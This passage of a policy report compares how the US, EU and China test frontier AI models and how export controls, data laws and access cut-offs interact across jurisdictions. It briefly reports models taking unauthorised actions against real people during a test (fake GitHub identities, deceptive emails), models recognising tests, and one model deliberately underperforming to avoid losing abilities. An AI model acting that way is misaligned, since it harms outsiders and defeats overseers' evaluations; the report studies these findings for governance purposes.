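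Moonshot then published the weights under a custom licence, TechInformed reports. The assessment had no legal force, so neither government could have used it to stop the release. It was mainly useful for warning defenders about what anyone would soon be able to download. AISI had separately found that open models were catching up with closed ones in hacking ability during 2026, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic.

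### How the EU tests models

In the EU, developers do most of the testing. A developer that has signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice first writes its own scale of risk tiers, usually based on what a model can do, and decides what level of risk it will accept. It then tests the model for the four risks in the Code and may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.

The code lists methods developers can use, including question sets, simulated tasks, deliberate attacks on the model's safeguards, and experiments that measure how much a model helps a novice. Under the code, testers should try as hard to get dangerous results as a realistic attacker would. The code suggests giving them at least 20 working days for most evaluations, which is close to the 30 calendar days in the American order.

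Signatories must normally bring in independent outside evaluators too. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could be important for biological tests, because few organisations have both the expertise and permission to handle the material.

Before the Commission runs its own tests under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office consults the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Office can also talk to the developer about its internal tests and safeguards before asking for access. The formal request must state its purpose, legal basis, deadline and the possible fines.

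The quality of a Commission test will depend heavily on which version of the model the Commission gets. If it has only the public API, the safeguards may hide what a determined attacker could get out of the model. The act also allows access through "further appropriate technical means", a phrase that should be broad enough for the Commission to request a version without safeguards, though a developer could dispute that.

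No Article 92 evaluation is publicly known. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to two American models in September, but the Commission is not known to have used Article 92 for this. For now, the Commission relies mainly on developers' reports and its own requests for information. It has stronger legal powers than American officials have under Executive Order 14409, but those officials can test covered models before release if the developer cooperates.

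### Chinese tests of frontier risks

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It sets two limits for each risk. A model below the "yellow line" needs only routine monitoring, while one that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release. If a model crosses the "red line", its developer should suspend development or release.

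The laboratory then tested leading Chinese and foreign models for seven risks, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most had crossed it for biology and chemistry. The models dated from mid-2025, so the reassuring result on cyberattacks is weak evidence about Kimi K3, which completed a simulated network attack a year later.

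Chinese official documents mention many of the same dangers. In September 2025 the national cybersecurity standards committee published version 2.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, whose listed risks include loss of control and the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In its 2024 requirements for generative AI, which set out the content tests, the committee also told developers to watch for models that could deceive people or copy themselves, but it set no pass mark for either.

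China has no direct equivalent of the British institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in early 2025, is a network of universities and research institutes that mainly represents the country in international discussions. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, under the industry ministry, runs safety benchmarks. Concordia AI tracks cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from Chinese, American and European developers.

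The two frameworks are voluntary, and so are the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made in December 2024. The content tests are mandatory before a company offers a chatbot to the public, but a model could pass them and still cross a red line for biological weapons. Officials could privately tell the company not to release the model, but only if someone had tested it for that risk and told them the result.

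The testers are not wholly independent either. The Shanghai AI Laboratory develops its own models, so it has an interest in how its competitors score. But it published its methods, so other researchers can check them.

### Shared risks and methods

Cyberattacks are the clearest concern common to all three systems. Testers in each can use collections of known flaws, hacking puzzles and simulated networks, and a successful attack is easy to recognise. All three also cover biological and chemical weapons, although in the United States this falls under the wider work of the Commerce Department's centre, not Executive Order 14409. The EU's code and the Chinese frameworks cover loss of control, which the American order does not mention.

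Governments could start by repeating each other's published tests. ExploitBench and Kimi K3's weights are both public, so researchers in Shanghai or Brussels could rerun that part of the assessment without involving the US government. They could not do the same for the American models, because the developers offer the versions without safeguards only to testers they trust.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on best practice, according to AISI. The United States and the EU are members, but China is not.

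Accepting foreign results would reduce risk as well as save money, because the tests themselves can be dangerous. Nolan reports that in July, AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol against real people and organisations. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and turned off their main cyber safeguards for the test. If every government repeated such tests, there would be more chances for something to go wrong.

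### Why governments don't accept each other's results

Secrecy is the most basic obstacle, because European officials cannot rely on an NSA assessment if they don't know which tests it used or what counted as passing. Conner also asks whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. ENISA's access in September suggests the framework does not ban sharing completely, but it could still require a delay. Secrecy is sometimes justified, since a detailed test of weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon, but it is harder to justify for the rules on who takes part.

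The thresholds also differ, so the NSA, a developer in the EU and researchers in Shanghai could agree on a test result and still disagree about whether the model was safe to release. Suppose a closed model completed the simulated network attack in five of ten attempts. The NSA might classify it as a covered model, but outsiders could not predict whether it would. In the EU, the developer would compare the result with risk tiers it had written itself, so two companies could draw different conclusions from the same score. In Shanghai, researchers would check whether the model had crossed a yellow or red line.

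Political rivalry makes the results harder to trust. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points as well as for their abilities. A Chinese ministry would be unlikely to see CAISI as neutral, and American officials would probably be just as wary of a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai.

Models can also recognise when they are being tested. In a 2025 study, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or hide what it can do. In 2024, Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet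 deliberately did badly on arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead its developer to remove some of its abilities.

A foreign government can accept a finding of danger more readily than a finding of safety. If Kimi K3 breaks into a simulated network, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it recognizes the simulation. If another model fails, it may lack the ability, have been badly prompted or be deliberately underperforming. To rely on a finding of safety, the government would need to know whether the testers could read the model's reasoning, switch off its safeguards and train it to perform as well as it can.

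## When several governments' rules apply to one model

A single model can come under Chinese export rules, American chip licences and EU product law, because its weights, servers and customers may be in different countries. The two invented cases below show which government has authority at each step. "In force" marks a rule that applied in early December 2026, "draft" a published proposal, and "inference" an interpretation that no court or agency has confirmed.

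### A Chinese model on American chips in Singapore

Suppose a Beijing laboratory publishes the weights of the 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the earlier example, which took 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A Singaporean company downloads them and runs the model on Nvidia chips. A German software firm rents access from that company and sells employers a tool that uses the model to rank job applicants.

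China's rules apply first. The laboratory apparently already has to register the release with MOFCOM, and under the draft catalogue it would need an automatic licence. The draft would prohibit the export if the laboratory had trained the model on core data. Open releases have continued. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 became available for download while the draft was open for comment, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

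The EU can set terms for the release, but it has no power to approve it in advance. Once people in the EU can download the model, the laboratory is its provider and must meet the full duties for systemic risk because of the amount of compute used in training.

The United States has more influence over the next step. Since November, the Singaporean company has needed an American licence to import new AI chips. The separate limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies should not apply, because the customer is German. This is an inference from the rule, which counts computing power supplied to Chinese companies regardless of who developed the model.

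The answer changes if the Beijing laboratory rents the servers itself to run an API. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, a model of the same size. With Nvidia's B300s, one such installation has a total processing performance of:

64 × 54,000 ≈ 3.5 million

The limit is 12 million, so the laboratory could rent three installations, but the operator would need an American licence to supply a fourth.

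Singapore decides which data centres companies may build on its territory, and in February 2025 it charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. China has little control over a copy of a model that is already abroad, but it still has power over the developer. The think tank ORF Middle East interprets China's order against Meta's purchase of Manus as a signal that moving a company to Singapore does not remove a model developed in China from Beijing's authority.

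German and EU authorities decide whether the hiring tool can stay on sale. The firm also has to protect applicants' personal data when sending it to Singapore, whose privacy law the EU has not recognised as equivalent to its own. In June 2025, Berlin's data-protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove the DeepSeek app because it sent users' data to China. The firm avoids that problem by running the weights in Singapore.

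Under the Commission's guidelines, the firm would become the model's provider if it retrained the model with more than about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. It would also become the provider if the laboratory had forbidden use of the model in the EU. In that case, the firm would have to give the AI Office documents about a training run it knew almost nothing about.

| Step | Who can stop it | Who else can set terms | Status |
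|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory publishes the weights | China | EU | Registration and EU duties in force; Chinese licences in draft |
| Singaporean company imports chips | United States | Singapore | In force |
| It runs the model for the German firm | Singapore | EU, on personal data | Inference that the US rental limit does not apply |
| It rents servers to the laboratory | United States, above the limit | Singapore | In force |
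| German firm sells the tool | Germany and the EU | None directly | In force; high-risk duties from December 2027 |

### EU document requests and Chinese secrecy

If the AI Office asks the Beijing laboratory how it trained the model, the laboratory must supply its technical documentation because it cannot rely on the open-source exemption.

Two sets of Chinese rules could hinder organisations in China from giving the AI Office documentation about a model. The draft catalogue restricts the export of a powerful model's core technology, some of which detailed documentation might contain. But China's regulations define a technology export as a transfer through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and answering a regulator is arguably none of these. The Data Security Law is the more serious obstacle. It forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial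 or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. The AI Office plausibly counts as such a body because it can impose fines, but this is an inference.

No public dispute of this kind has yet involved an AI model. The closest case concerns Nuctech, a Chinese state-owned maker of security scanners. In April 2024, the European Commission inspected Nuctech's European offices while investigating whether Chinese subsidies distorted competition, and asked for employees' mailboxes. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for foreign subsidies*, Nuctech refused, saying that the emails were on its parent company's servers in China and that handing them over would break Chinese law. The Commission can fine a company up to 1 percent of its annual turnover for obstructing such an inspection, and can add daily penalties.

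Nuctech asked the EU's General Court to suspend the demand, but the court refused in an interim ruling. Skadden's *EU Court Upholds Commission’s Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (2024) explains that the judge found no evidence that the European subsidiaries couldn't reach the data, or that complying would force the group to break Chinese law. At the main hearing in April 2026, Nuctech said it had since handed over information "under duress". Crofts (2026) reports in *EU court questions Nuctech’s ‘accessibility’ of Chinese information in FSR raid* that the judges asked whether Nuctech's choice of where to keep its data might undermine EU enforcement.

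On 15 May, China's justice ministry declared the Commission's demands "unjustified extraterritorial jurisdiction measures", according to Cleary Gottlieb's *China Designates EC FSR Measures during EC Investigation of Nuctech as “Unjustified”* (2026). Squire Patton Boggs' *China’s first prohibition order targets the EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation* calls this the first prohibition order under new Chinese regulations against foreign jurisdiction, issued a week after the commerce ministry's own first blocking order. Conflict of Laws, a legal blog, notes that the regulations rank above the commerce ministry's older blocking rules. The subsidy investigation and the main court case were still open in June, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech*.

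If China issued a similar order about the AI Act, a Chinese AI laboratory could argue more convincingly than Nuctech could in 2024 that Chinese law prevents it from complying with an EU request. But the laboratory would have less room to refuse, because its EU representative should already hold the documentation when the AI Office asks for it. A laboratory that kept all its documentation in Beijing would have broken that duty before any conflict over a particular request arose.

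The Commission would still have trouble punishing a laboratory that gives its weights away and has no European revenue or assets. It could fine the laboratory but might never collect the money, and a recall would not remove existing copies. Much of the burden would then fall on the German firm, which needs information about the model for its own high-risk assessment.

### An American model that Europeans need a licence to use

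In the second case, an American developer sells a model in the EU. The Commerce Department then sends it a letter like the one Anthropic received on 12 June, requiring a licence for every foreign person. The AI Office decides to test the model itself. No such American licence requirement was publicly in force in December 2026.

The AI Act still applies, because the developer has already put the model on the EU market. If the letter had arrived before the European launch, the developer might never have offered the model there, and the Commission's position would be much weaker. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the act's exclusion for research and testing makes that doubtful for a model with no link to the European market. An American licence requirement could therefore leave the EU unable to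 inspect some of the models that worry American officials most.

Documents are easier to share. A risk assessment or a list of incidents probably contains no controlled technology, though training code probably does. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered the AI Office's questions this autumn, so American law did not bar all replies. But they could not lawfully pass on classified findings from the National Security Agency's tests without permission, so a developer might know that its model had crossed the secret American threshold and be unable to tell the AI Office.

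Testing the model is harder, because officials in Brussels are foreign persons. Under a letter like June's, the developer could not give them a login without a licence. Flying them to San Francisco wouldn't help, because the rule on deemed exports covers foreign persons inside the United States too. The Commission could instead appoint an American expert in the United States, but BIS might answer that this expert was working for a foreign government. Any attack code the model produced might also need its own licence before it went to Brussels.

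All of this assumes that using a hosted model counts as an export, which no court has decided. A developer facing conflicting demands from the two authorities would probably not wait for a ruling. The EU can fine it 3 percent of turnover, but people who criminally violate American export law can face up to 20 years in prison. The Commission could also order the model withdrawn from the European market, but the American letter would already have had much the same effect.

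| Question | In force | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Does the AI Act apply? | Yes, once the model is on the EU market | Probably not if the US letter kept it out from the start |
| Can the AI Office get documents? | It can demand them and fine a refusal | Risk reports need no US licence; training code does |
| Can it test the model? | It can demand access through an API or source code | BIS can require a licence for EU officials |
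| Can it punish a refusal? | Yes, if the refusal is intentional or negligent | A US prohibition may be a defence |

The simplest solution is for BIS to license the AI Office. Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations two weeks after his first letter, so the US government can do this quickly if it wants to.

### Europe's wait for Mythos

The EU has already had a milder version of this dispute. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, an early version of its strongest model. ORF Middle East reports that the White House blocked a plan to expand the group to 120. European institutions, including Germany's central bank, also wanted access to find weaknesses in their own systems.

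In late May, Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to ask for access. Anthropic held that it needed clearance from Washington before giving foreign governments access, according to Quartz (2026). American officials therefore had a say over European access before they issued any formal order.

Anthropic then invited ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to use the model. After the June order, the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept the preview while ENISA was cut off, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). But ENISA may never have had working access. On 1 July, the Commission said the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

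ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Lutnick had withdrawn his order ten weeks earlier, so it explains only part of the delay. The Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that a Commission spokesman had earlier said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. Those powers may have encouraged Anthropic to agree, but ENISA wanted the model mainly for defence, so this does not show whether the AI Office can force a test against Washington's wishes.

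### How other countries responded to the June cut-off

The leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, met in Evian, France, a few days after the order. The EU's leaders chose not to confront Washington and spoke of rebuilding a "circle of trust". Europe was still asking for access to Mythos, which gave it a practical reason for restraint. President Emmanuel Macron was blunter, warning that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

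*Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, from France's official advisers on AI, the French AI and Digital Council, says that the suspension made the much-discussed "kill switch" a reality, but that a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services such as office software is unlikely. According to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*, members of the European Parliament questioned an Anthropic employee in July about the security of the company's products, and the episode led them to question Europe's reliance on foreign AI.

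Canada's AI strategy already supported a domestic developer, Cohere, and open models. Law professor Michael Geist, in *Why Being Locked Out of Frontier AI is The Sovereignty Threat*, doubts that this is enough, because Canada cannot outspend the American companies and many organisations cannot rely on open models alone. He wants Canada to use its trade talks with the United States to secure a promise that Canadian firms will face the same security requirements as American ones, with no exclusion by nationality. If that fails, he wants Canada to get priority over other allies. Seeking priority would work against any joint effort by the countries that the order affected.

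Some governments had lowered their expectations before June. In May, a Singaporean minister told parliament not to assume the country would always get early access to frontier models. *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership*, a Korea Times opinion column from Evian, argued that countries should worry less about owning a leading model than about having several they can use.

### Woodward and Rogoyski's layered strategy

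Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, develop this idea in the most detail. They think almost no country outside the United States and China can realistically train models that keep up with the leaders. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and a one-gigawatt data centre costs close to $40 billion. A single frontier cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which draws about 5 megawatts.

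They recommend several layers of protection, so that losing a foreign model reduces what a country can do without leaving it helpless:

- governments negotiate *access guarantees*, with published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies;
- hospitals, utilities and ministries run important models on servers inside the country;
- they keep downloaded open weights as a fallback and regularly practise switching to them;
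- small countries share computing centres with their neighbours.

Important users should also have two independent suppliers, preferably one from each of the producing countries. As a foundation for these measures, Woodward and Rogoyski want steady spending on training people and on basic computer security, which they think protects a poor country more per pound than training a model would.

Their cost estimates are orders of magnitude:

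| Element | Indicative cost |
|---|---|
| Domestic servers for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Control over data and legal power to audit systems | Modest, mainly legal and administrative |
| Adapting an open model to national languages | Under $10 million per model |
| Testing capacity and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

The first figure looks reasonable. At November's rental price of $7.19 per B300 per hour, 64 chips would cost:

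64 × $7.19 × 8,760 hours ≈ $4 million a year

That is one minimum installation of a model like Kimi K3. A national service would need many, along with buildings, power and staff.

The access guarantees are the least secure layer. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance reports doubts that the United States is a credible long-term partner, and notes that countries without something Washington wants have little to bargain with. A country with leverage, such as a scarce mineral, may be able to use it only once before buyers go elsewhere. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of satellite navigation. European governments paid for the Galileo system although they were allied with the United States, which ran GPS, because no promise could rule out that it would deny them service.

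Contracts have a similar weakness. In *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open*, Ballesteros and Berild Lundblad (2026) suggest that public buyers ask for continued access, fallback assets and penalties if a service disappears. But they concede that a large customer has leverage mainly over companies, and much less over a government acting on security grounds. A promise to hand over the weights in an emergency would probably fail too, because an order like June's would forbid the transfer. The customer would need to hold the weights before any such order.

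Regional pooling costs each member less, but the members must agree on what to buy and who gets to use it. The Stanford memo predicts serious collective action problems and suggests that Washington might respond to a rival bloc by offering its members separate deals.

Open weights are a stronger fallback because no government can switch off a stored copy. They are also good enough for many purposes. ORF Middle East cites data showing that by April 2026, Chinese models processed over 45 percent of the text on OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many models. But China could withhold the next model, and the United States might restrict Chinese open models too. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a dependent country could then have its main supplier and its fallback under the same jurisdiction.

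Woodward and Rogoyski answer three broader objections. The first is that controls on software always leak, as American limits on encryption did in the 1990s. They reply that controls can fail slowly, and that losing access for a year would still do damage. The second is that AI's hacking abilities may level off, which would make an older model sufficient for longer. They think it unwise to plan on this, because the best public models in early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best ones 18 months earlier. The third is that June was an aberration. Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works, although the two admit to generalising from one case.

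They say less about the chips that local servers need. Kimi K3's weights are free, but the most practical hardware for running them comes from Nvidia. Under the present rules, a German ministry can buy that hardware without an American licence, but a Malaysian ministry needs one. It would therefore have to apply to BIS for the hardware meant to protect it against an American cut-off.
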